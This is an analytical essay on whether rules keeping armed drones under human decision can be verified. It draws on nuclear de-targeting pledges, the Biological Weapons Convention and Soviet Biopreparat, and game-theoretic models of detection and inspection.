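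Aiming a missile in a silo means giving its guidance computer the data for a flight to a particular place, so de-targeting changed only that data and left the warhead alone. The United States removed the targets from its newer missiles, the Peacekeeper and Trident. The older Minuteman III's computer needs a target at all times, so it assigned those missiles points in the open ocean.

According to Blair, the Russians set their land-based missiles to what they called a "zero flight plan" but left several wartime targets in each missile's memory. The General Staff could aim every missile in a silo at the United States again within ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network called Signal-A. That was about 1% of the fifteen minutes that, by Blair's account, Russia allowed for detecting an attack, deciding and launching.

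Officials on both sides openly said that de-targeting could be reversed. On the day of the announcement, an American official told reporters that crews could put targets back "within a matter of minutes" and that the two sides had planned no verification. Asked whether Russia had objected to verification, the official answered that "the issue didn't really come up" (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official*, 1994). General Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, said on American television that the two sides relied on "total confidence to one another" and that he could return everything to the way it had been.

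### What the de-targeting pledge was worth

The official who briefed reporters said the change would build confidence and add protection against accidental launches. The added protection seems real for American missiles. Blair, who thought the pledge "entirely cosmetic and symbolic", accepted that an American missile launched by mistake would now land in the ocean. But he claimed that a Russian one would switch back at launch to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. If he was right, the Russians gained more safety than the Americans from the same promise. His account rested on his own research, which outsiders could not confirm either.

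Drones would raise the same issue. Two armies might both promise to keep their drones in remote mode, but if the software crashed, one army's drones might hold their fire while the other's switched to autonomous mode. A rule about operating modes therefore needs to specify what the machine does when something fails, and a rival would have reason to ask about this before asking which mode is in use.

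Secretary of Defense William Perry wrote in 1996 that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting", according to *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (Weldon, 1997). That same year, Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, claimed that de-targeting had "eliminated the risk to us of an accidental launch". Clinton told audiences some 130 times that Russian missiles no longer pointed at Americans, according to a count that Representative Curt Weldon put into the Congressional Record (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, 1997). Weldon, a Republican who wanted missile defences, complained that the president was stating as fact something nobody could check.

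Weldon proposed requiring the president to certify whether the United States could verify the pledge and how long re-targeting would take. Ronald Dellums, the senior Democrat in the debate, shared the concern but argued that the law should not demand certainty about things nobody could know. He asked for a report instead. Neither man defended the claim that Americans knew where Russian missiles were aimed.

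A de-targeting pledge that no one can check can lead people to lower their guard. On 25 January 1995, eight months after the pledge took effect, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack. Russia put its launch-on-warning forces on alert, and Yeltsin held an emergency conference with his nuclear suitcase activated. De-targeting gave him no extra time to discover the mistake. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel called for states to stop keeping missiles constantly ready to fire in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). This could delay a launch by hours or days if, for instance, crews had to fetch the warheads from a depot.

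Supporters of the pledge argued more modestly that it had symbolic value as a sign of better relations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Most of the criticism above does not undercut that argument. American and Russian officers had also explained to each other in detail how they would de-target their missiles, which the official at the White House briefing called astonishing. Those talks gave each side some knowledge of the other's procedures, though neither could check the result.

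### Eleven bomber bases

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992 had no verification either, but outsiders could see some of the results. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and dismantle its ground forces' tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later (Klotz, Koch and Miller, *Unfinished Business*, 2011).

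Bush also ended the constant alert of American bombers. The next morning, crews at all eleven Strategic Air Command bases started their aircraft and taxied them out of the alert areas, as Koch (2012) describes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. It was the first time in more than thirty years that no American bomber was on alert. Satellites could photograph the empty alert areas and any bomber that returned to them. Governments that had hosted the weapons also knew when they left. The US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's policy brief of the same title.

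Outsiders had less evidence of what Russia did, because warheads are small and nobody outside could count those in Russian depots. American officials have since accused Russia of not carrying out all of its commitments. The United States also kept some options open. It held on to warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles and did not decide to retire them until 2010, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*.

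Both governments also wanted to do what they had promised. As the Soviet Union broke up, both feared that Moscow would lose control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. An unverified promise is easier to believe when a rival can see why the other side would keep it anyway. The initiatives are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that an unverified human-decision rule would hold if an army wanted to break it.

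### Why a rival might believe a pledge

The most direct study of whether rivals believe such promises is *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2024), in which Talmadge, Narang and Michelini examined the Soviet, Chinese and Indian cases. They found that an adversary believes a no-first-use pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the pledging state has no ability to strike first. These conditions are rare. Even a latent ability to fire first was usually enough to keep a hostile rival suspicious.

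Their theory rests on costly signals, meaning acts that a deceiver would be less willing to perform than an honest state. Suppose a rival initially thinks a pledge is equally likely to be honest or false. If every honest state would sign and so would nine out of ten dishonest ones, a signature raises the probability of honesty from 50% to only 53%. If every honest state would also move its warheads to a distant depot, but only one in five dishonest states would, the move raises the probability from 50% to 83%. Expense alone would not make the move persuasive, since a deceiver could pay it too, but storing warheads far away removes the surprise that a first strike needs.

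Western analysts have long believed that China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which fits its no-first-use pledge. But this kind of restraint supports a pledge only as long as the state maintains it. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found that China was building about 300 new missile silos. Missiles in silos can be useful for retaliation, but they are most useful with their warheads already fitted, and a rival cannot see whether they are. China has not changed its pledge since then, but the visible evidence for it has become weaker.

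An army could store its drones' computing modules in a separate depot to convince rivals that it would keep the drones in remote mode. This would be a much weaker signal than storing warheads separately, because a mechanic can refit a small module quickly and a rival might not notice. The army could instead buy only drones whose computers are too weak to recognise targets, and publish the orders. That signal would be credible because the army would lose the ability to attack through jamming, but few armies would want to give that up.

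### A promise that only a war can test

Sceptics point out that a promise about nuclear war can be tested only in a war that has not happened. China has not used nuclear weapons first in the 62 years since its pledge, but neither has the United States, which never made one. The 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union was one of the few near-tests, and China, with a far smaller arsenal, had strong reasons not to use nuclear weapons first anyway. Promises that a person will decide on nuclear use have the same weakness.

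Defense One's *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling* (2021) takes the sceptics' argument further, claiming that a no-first-use pledge would not fundamentally change an adversary's behaviour even if undeniable evidence supported it. It also argues that an American pledge would "wreak havoc" in NATO, because Britain and France have no such policy and Russia would exploit the split.

The second objection undermines the first. If a pledge can divide an alliance, it has effects long before a war. Allies would ask whether the United States still meant to defend them with nuclear weapons, and might build up their own forces. The state that made the promise would have less reason to buy weapons useful mainly for striking first, or to train crews to use them. After some years its generals might have no good first-strike plan to offer a president in a crisis.

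A no-first-use pledge can shape military planning, but the Soviet case shows that it need not. After Soviet leaders made their pledge, their officers kept rehearsing plans that contradicted it. Changes in budgets, exercises and deployments would be evidence that a pledge shapes planning, and rivals can observe some of them. Talmadge and colleagues concluded that an American pledge would probably bring smaller benefits than its advocates claim.

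Armies use drones in war every day, so a false promise to follow human-decision rules for them would be tested thousands of times. Unlike with nuclear pledges, rivals could learn something about whether the promise was true without waiting for a catastrophe.

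## What does the Biological Weapons Convention show about a ban without inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives nobody the power to inspect. It resembles a human-decision rule because forbidden and permitted work use the same equipment, and outsiders have trouble telling them apart. The Soviet Union broke the ban on a huge scale for 17 years. Most other parties seem to have kept it, though perhaps for reasons that do not apply to fast autonomous weapons.

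### A weapon Washington had already given up

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before the Convention existed. National Security Council staff had reported in a summary for his review that no nation was known to consider the weapons vital to its security. The weapons were also a nuisance to keep because biological agents decay. Replacing the wheat rust alone, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year at a cost of $800,000. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness, according to the National Security Archive. Public anger over the Vietnam War added to the pressure.

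The same staff summary described intelligence on the subject as "necessarily very limited" and noted that virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents. The White House therefore knew it would struggle to detect cheating. It still backed a treaty that Britain had drafted that August, as Kissinger informed the departments in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but negotiators dropped that provision in talks with Moscow, which opposed intrusive checks. The United States had little to lose by signing without inspections, because it was giving up the weapons anyway and the treaty would at least bind others.

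The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists two remedies for a party that suspects another. Under Article V, states consult one another, and under Article VI, a state can ask the Security Council to investigate. All parties must cooperate with any investigation. But five countries can veto an investigation, and three of them, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, were the treaty's official custodians.

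Article I forbids germs and toxins only in types and quantities that cannot be justified for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. Like the two-mode drone, a fermentation tank looks the same whether its owner plans to make vaccines or weapons.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat in 1973–74, shortly after signing the treaty. Officially it was a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, and some of its staff did make them. Its main purpose was to develop agents for the Ministry of Defence and build plants that could mass-produce them in a war. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus, and tried to breed bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and that the whole programme, including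 the military's own laboratories, employed about twice as many. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime.

According to Alibek, he and his colleagues did not believe that the Americans had stopped. The United States had no inspectors to whom it could show the laboratories it had closed, and its scientists were still openly doing defensive research, which looked like cover to a suspicious rival. The lack of inspections therefore protected the Soviet programme and left the United States unable to prove that it had stopped. Mistrust may also have been a convenient excuse for the Soviets to continue their programme.

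### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. The KGB took away hospital records, and the authorities blamed meat from infected animals. Reports of an epidemic reached a Russian émigré magazine in West Germany that autumn. In March 1980 the American government used the treaty's consultation procedure to ask Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow again blamed infected meat.

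The story could have been true, because people do catch anthrax from meat and the disease was common among livestock in the region. Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 to present their evidence. Meselson, whose studies had helped to end the American programme, found their account plausible, but other American scientists and officials did not. Neither side had the right to visit the city, so they could not settle the argument.

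Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the victims, and these pointed to inhaled spores. From interviews and records, the team worked out that most victims had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the laboratory on the day of the leak. Sheep and cows had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way. The team published these findings in 1994 and estimated that the cloud had contained less than a gram of spores. They were lucky to find so much evidence of so small a leak. The evidence proved only that this laboratory had handled dangerous anthrax as an aerosol, and it proved nothing about Biopreparat.

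### Two defectors and an admission

A defector and visiting experts revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a network of laboratories and work on drug-resistant plague. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had cleaned up but could not hide the buildings, and the visitors saw production equipment too large for the claimed purposes and a steel test chamber with dents that they attributed to explosions. Soviet officials continued to insist that the work was defensive.

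Alibek joined a return visit to American sites that December, found no weapons programme, and emigrated to the United States in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In May 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. His government declared to the UN that an offensive programme had run until March 1992. The treaty had come into force in March 1975, so the breach had lasted 17 years, and Western governments had good evidence of its scale for only the last two or three.

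In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits. Western teams saw several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Russia never let the Western teams into its military biological laboratories, and the process had petered out by 1996. The US State Department has assessed since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

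An accident, hidden tissue samples, a senior insider and a change of government exposed the breach, not the treaty's own procedures. But the 1991 visits were useful once Pasechnik had said where to look.

### The protocol that Washington rejected

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, had a 218-page compromise text. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, inspectors would routinely visit some of the declared sites, and a state that suspected a breach could ask for an investigation at short notice. On 23 and 24 July that year, over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported finishing the protocol on the basis of this text, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002).

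The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text "even with changes". The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons:

1. Chemical weapons need ingredients that only a limited number of recognisable plants can make, so inspectors can list the plants, and an unlisted one arouses suspicion. Almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing.
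2. Inspectors would visit a small sample of a nearly random selection of sites, mostly in countries with a large biotechnology industry, which were the least likely to cheat.
3. Even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.
4. Visits could expose trade secrets and the American programme to defend against biological attack, which was the largest of any country at the talks.

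A calculation illustrates the second objection. If a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 and receives ten visits a year, each site has, on average, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a visit that year. A cheating country would lower its risk of a visit further by using an undeclared site.

Pearson and colleagues called the American reasoning illogical. They had never expected the protocol to catch every cheat, and described it as one more tool. Declarations and follow-up questions would make a secret programme riskier by creating anomalies that a guilty state had to explain. Pearson and colleagues therefore expected proliferators not to join. This weakens their case a little, since inspectors would then mostly visit honest states, although refusing to join would attract attention. They also pointed out that the United States was accusing several parties of cheating without using the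 consultation procedure it already had.

The Soviet case supports each side on a different point. Routine visits to declared sites would probably have missed most of Biopreparat. But the experts who went in 1991 learned something useful because they were following up a specific lead, contrary to Mahley's third reason. An international right to investigate outbreaks might have resolved the dispute over Sverdlovsk within months. The United States itself proposed a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks in November 2001, after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists.

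Few states wanted to continue without the United States, and the negotiators could not even agree on a final report (Acronym Institute, 2001). Export controls were another difficulty. Mahley quoted a delegation that wanted states to scrap their separate export controls on biological materials once the protocol was in force, which the states that ran those controls were unlikely to accept.

### Sixty per cent file a report

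Instead of inspectors, the parties have an annual report, which they agreed on in 1986. Each state is meant to describe its high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons programme. The Soviet Union took part from the start but did not mention its own weapons programme. In 2024 a record 113 states, about 60% of the parties, sent a report, up from 106 the year before, according to CBW Events (2025), a newsletter that follows the talks. Another 108 reports had arrived by 12 September 2025.

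Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that before 2021 no more than half of the parties had sent a report in any single year. They also criticised the lack of analysis and the number of reports that states keep from the public. The treaty's secretariat, which collects the reports, has four staff positions and no mandate to check them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has its own inspectorate.

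In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification. According to UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC*, this was the first formal discussion of verification under the treaty in 20 years. Even if the group succeeds, it will not produce inspectors. On verification, its draft report would set up another working group, open to all parties, to discuss what checks should cover, such as prohibited activities, quantities of agents and delivery equipment. Delegates have argued over whether any resulting arrangements could be "legally binding", and the United States questioned that phrase in August 2026.

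By the end of that month's session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally. The group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it was due to report to a Review Conference in 2027. It works by consensus, so any party can still block the draft, and agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole draft fails. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

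Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. At the parties' annual meeting in December 2025, delegates could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and none of the dozen or so who spoke explicitly supported Russia's position, according to CBW Events (2025). Yet Russia also says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification, and a state can safely demand strict inspections if it expects others to refuse them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, repeated the call for such a protocol in September 2026, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*.

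### Blinding lasers and poison gas

Other bans without inspectors have worked better than the Soviet record suggests. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The technology was ready, since China had offered a portable model for sale that year and the United States had cancelled one of its own just before the agreement. No army is known to have used such a weapon on a large scale since.

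The laser protocol has a loophole much like the one for drones, since it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use dazzlers, which blind briefly but can burn a retina if fired from too close. But a state that deliberately blinded enemy soldiers would leave hundreds of survivors with injuries that an eye doctor could recognise. It would also gain little, because an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him.

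Poison gas was more useful than biological weapons, and the ban on it was less effective. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war and had no inspectors. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. Both countries were parties to the protocol, and both were fighting opponents who could not retaliate with chemical weapons.

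### Why drones are a harder case

CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with an "underlying success", since biological weapons did not become as widespread as many had feared. South Africa, also a party, had a secret programme in the 1980s, smaller than the Soviet one, but known violations are few. It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved, because most armies had little reason to want germs, which work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. A drone that attacks without waiting for an operator is more useful, since it reacts faster and keeps working when someone jams its radio. States are much less likely to show the same restraint with such a weapon, and the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons even though they were supposedly useless.

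A drone's operating mode is also easier to hide than a germ programme, because the owner can replace the drone's software in minutes. Biopreparat needed factories, test chambers and tens of thousands of employees, and could not remove them before the visitors arrived in 1991.

The number of employees matters because Western governments learned most about Biopreparat from one of them, Pasechnik. If Biopreparat had an average of 20,000 staff over the 15 years before he left, it had one important defector per 300,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret team of 200 programmers would produce one every 1,500 years. This estimate is crude, and programmers might be more likely to speak out. Most of Biopreparat's staff knew little about its purpose, and Soviet citizens could hardly travel, while a drone developer in Ukraine has talked openly about attacks without human oversight. But a rival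 relying on insiders to reveal violations should still expect far fewer of them from a small software team.

Anyone who breaks a human-decision rule with drones has to use them to benefit, and so leaves wreckage and witnesses. The Soviet Union benefited from its biological weapons without ever firing them, and only an accident produced victims whom outsiders could study. But the anthrax released in Sverdlovsk was itself a forbidden substance, whereas a burnt truck doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose it as a target.

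## When does it pay to keep a rule whose breach is hard to see?

The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for 17 years, while most other parties seem to have kept it. None of them faced inspectors, so the difference probably came from what each could gain by cheating and what it expected to lose if others found out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how likely discovery must be to make cheating a bad choice.

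### Two armies and a temptation

Suppose two rival armies have promised to keep their drones in remote mode. In each period, say a month, each army either complies or secretly uses the autonomous mode. Four results are possible for an army:

- T, if it cheats while the other complies
- R, if both comply
- P, if both cheat
- S, if it complies while the other cheats

The armies face a prisoner's dilemma when each prefers T to R, R to P, and P to S. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so both end up with P although both would prefer R. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, an army that cheats also risks losing future cooperation.

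Suppose that once an army catches the other cheating, both use the autonomous mode for good. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that a breach is discovered in a given period. Let d be the discount factor, which measures how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. At d = 0.9 it is worth 90% as much. A government has a low d if it is fighting for survival or doubts that the treaty will last. The threshold for p follows in four steps:

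1. An army that always complies earns R in every period, which is worth R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).
2. An army that cheats once earns T now. With probability p its rival notices, and from the next period on it earns only P, worth P/(1 − d).
3. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and the army goes back to earning R.
4. Cheating is therefore worth T + d[pP + (1 − p)R]/(1 − d). Compliance is worth at least as much when:

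p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The threshold is the same for an army that cheats in every period. It rises with the temptation to cheat, T − R, and falls with the value of cooperation, R − P. The table uses R = 3 and P = 1.

| Temptation payoff (T) | Discount factor (d) | Detection probability needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | about 6% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9 | about 39% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 350%, which is impossible |

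An army that cares about the future and gains little from cheating will keep its promise even if only 1 breach in 18 would be caught, but an army that cares less about the future and gains a lot will cheat even if it is certain to be caught. Nobody has measured these payoffs for drones, but war probably makes cheating more attractive, because jamming makes the autonomous mode more valuable and a government close to defeat cares less about next year.

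The 300-record audit would catch a state that cheats in one attack out of a thousand about 26% of the time, which is between the 6% and 39% thresholds. But that state gains very little from cheating. If its gain is proportional to f, the share of attacks that break the rule, then by the third row of the table, deterring it requires a detection probability of only 0.39 × f. A single random check finds a breach with probability f, which is more than enough. A sensible cheat would therefore evade the audit by leaving attacks out of the log or having an operator approve everything unread.

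### Late discovery and weak punishment

The threshold assumes that the rival finds out by the next period, but an audit of strike records would come months later. In the first row of the table, a period is one month. If discovery is certain but takes a year, an army that cheats throughout gains one unit a month for twelve months and then loses two units a month permanently. Discounted to the present, the gain is worth 7.2 and the loss 5.6, so the army gains by cheating. If discovery takes six months, the gain is worth 4.7 and the loss 10.6, so the army does better to keep the rule.

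A government with a discount factor of 0.9 a month is very impatient, since it values a payoff a year away at only 28% of the same payoff today. A government at peace would have a much higher factor, so a year's delay would hardly matter to it. But a government that fears losing a war might well have a factor as low as 0.9.

Discovery also has to lead to punishment. According to NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped doing so. One reason may be that punishment hurts the punisher too, partly because it gives up what is left of the agreement. If a victim responds to only one discovery in four, the first threshold in the table rises from 6% to 22%, and the third rises from 39% to 156%, which no inspector can achieve.

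### False alarms between honest armies

An army that keeps the rule can still look guilty, for example when jamming leaves a gap in its records. Let q be the chance of a false accusation in a given period, and suppose that a false accusation ends cooperation just as a true one would.

At q = 5%, cooperation between two honest armies lasts 20 periods on average. It has a 60% chance of surviving 10 periods and a 36% chance of surviving 20. With d = 0.9, the agreement's average value to each army falls from 3 to about 2.4 per period, compared with 1 for no agreement.

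False alarms also make cheating more attractive, because an army may suffer the punishment anyway and has a less valuable agreement to lose. If p₀ is the threshold without false alarms, the new one is:

p ≥ p₀ + q(T − P)/(R − P)

With T = 4 and d = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the detection threshold from 6% to 13%. With T = 10, it raises the threshold from 39% to 61%, and once false alarms exceed about 14%, even certain detection is not enough. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) noted the same effect in their model. A modest rate of false alarms changed their results little, but higher rates made a deal harder to sustain.

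An inspector who accepts weaker evidence will catch more cheats but also accuse more honest armies. A milder punishment would limit the damage from false accusations. If the armies suspended cooperation for five periods and then resumed it, two honest armies with a 5% false-alarm rate would cooperate about 80% of the time. Under permanent punishment, a false alarm would eventually end their cooperation for good. But the milder punishment deters less, so with T = 4 the required detection probability would rise from 13% to 21%.

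### An inspector who has to choose

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but it often depends on whether an inspector decides to look. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may want to break. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), such models began with disarmament problems in the 1960s and have since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

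In the simplest version, an army gains g if it cheats and no inspector comes, loses b if it cheats and one does, and gets nothing if it complies. The inspector loses c by inspecting and L by missing cheating. The army would comply if the inspector always came, making the visits a waste of money, but would always cheat if the inspector never came. Each side therefore has to act unpredictably.

The army is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of an inspection, x, satisfies:

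(1 − x)g − xb = 0, so x = g/(g + b)

The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying at home when the chance of cheating, y, satisfies:

yL = c, so y = c/L

If g = 1 and b = 4, the inspector comes 20% of the time. If c = 1 and L = 50, the army cheats 2% of the time. Raising the penalty b from 4 to 9 halves inspections but leaves cheating at 2%, because the inspector comes less often as the army grows more cautious. Cheaper inspections reduce cheating, but some remains as long as an inspection costs anything, because c/L is then above zero.

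This result assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, that each chooses without seeing the other's choice, and that no round affects another. It also assumes that missed cheating is worse for the inspector than paying for an inspection, that inspections always catch a cheat and never accuse an honest army, and that the inspector cannot commit to a schedule. If a treaty fixed the inspection rate at 25%, and the inspectors kept to it even when they never found anything, the army in the example would do better by always complying. It would be difficult to keep funding visits that find nothing.

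The assumption that inspections always work is the least realistic for an operating mode. If a visit catches a cheat with probability m, the inspector has to come with probability g/(m(g + b)), and the army cheats with probability c/(mL). At m = 25%, the inspector in the example has to come 80% of the time, and cheating rises to 8%. If m is below 20%, even inspecting in every period would not deter the army. The chance that a hangar visit catches a cheat is probably well below 20%.

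### Fear of being the only one who complies

The threshold formula leaves out S, the payoff to an army that complies while its rival cheats. It assumes that the rival will comply as long as compliance pays. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thought that states could not assume this, and that the fear of being exploited was the strongest cause of the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if none of them wants a war.

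Jervis argued that a state can be more trusting if it can survive being cheated, because it can wait to see what the other side does. For example, opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Similarly, an army with strong air defences and large reserves could keep its drones in remote mode until it saw that the rival's drones had switched out of it, but a small state whose front might collapse in a day could not wait that long.

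An honest army could also keep an autonomous mode ready and switch to it as soon as it noticed cheating, so it would lose only while the rival's breach went unnoticed. But the rival would then have the same reason to doubt the army's promise, since a mode kept for retaliation looks just like one kept for cheating.

Jervis suggested, among other remedies, breaking one large deal into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. Two navies might begin by applying the rule to uncrewed boats in one stretch of sea for six months, and extend it if nothing went wrong. Each navy would learn something from the trial only if it could notice a breach, so boats that meet every week would be a better start than missiles that nobody sees until a war.

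Jervis also thought that the dilemma nearly disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat in the disarmament talks between the wars, doubted that they could, because whether a weapon looked defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis replied that some cases are clear, such as fortifications, which cannot occupy anyone's territory. An operating mode is not a clear case, because the same software could protect a city from incoming drones or lead an attack on one. But a rule could allow the autonomous mode only in guns fixed to the ground, whose positions a rival could see by satellite.

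### Inspections that show too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even though it would save both sides money, because inspections have to meet two requirements. They must reveal enough for one side to trust that the other is not cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to win a war. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both.

A state may resist inspections because they would expose a weakness. In the 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would reveal how little it had in store, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Its ally France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had concealed its weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him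 overthrown, so a full inspection could have led to his death. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Other agreements avoided the problem. Between the wars the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for more limited inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

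Coe and Vaynman's formula for a deal without inspections, with some letters changed, shows why an operating mode is unusual:

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ dλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the total value that the deal saves. W is what the cheating side could win in a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of arming. Switching a drone's software costs almost nothing and nearly always works, so k is close to 0 and λ is close to 1. The term with τ then disappears, so detection no longer makes a difference.

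This happens because Coe and Vaynman assumed that arming takes many periods and that everyone learns immediately when it succeeds, since a newly armed state wants to use its power in negotiations. These assumptions fit a battleship or a nuclear bomb. But an army that has switched its drones to autonomous mode may prefer to keep that secret until a war starts, so the repeated game above describes it better.

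The conflict between transparency and security applies to drones. Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records ease it by letting a drone's owner withhold the video until it has lost its military value. But the longer the owner may wait, the weaker the deterrent. An army might consider the video safe to release after a year, though the calculation above shows that a year's delay can be too long to deter a government in a desperate war.

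Coe and Vaynman also considered an outside monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and keep out spies, but the CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. They also claimed that enough access could always make cheating visible in principle, even if the drawbacks of that access were too great, but this is doubtful when the rule governs an operating mode.

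### Technologies in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 kinds of military technology by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Wide use matters because inspecting a technology that is in use everywhere can expose many other secrets. They expected arms control to fail in a "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They placed cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 there. Of these, only biotechnology had produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they considered flawed because nobody could verify it.

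In the talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the Shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove that it would never serve as a weapon. The talks failed, as did two later rounds. Vaynman and Volpe blamed the technology more than the worsening relations between the superpowers, but both were obstacles at the same time, and a comparison of five technologies cannot fully separate their effects.

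The study measured the difference between soldiers and civilians, while a human-decision rule depends on the difference between two military uses of the same drone. The logic still applies, and the drone's two modes are hard to tell apart on nearly every feature the study examined, with patterns of use the only likely exception. Many weapons also share the technology, so inspecting one drone's software could expose every other weapon that uses it.

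But technologies can move into or out of the dead zone. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s nuclear missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used their well-known launch pads, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Armies could create a similar difference by buying a separate type of drone with a computer too weak to recognise targets.

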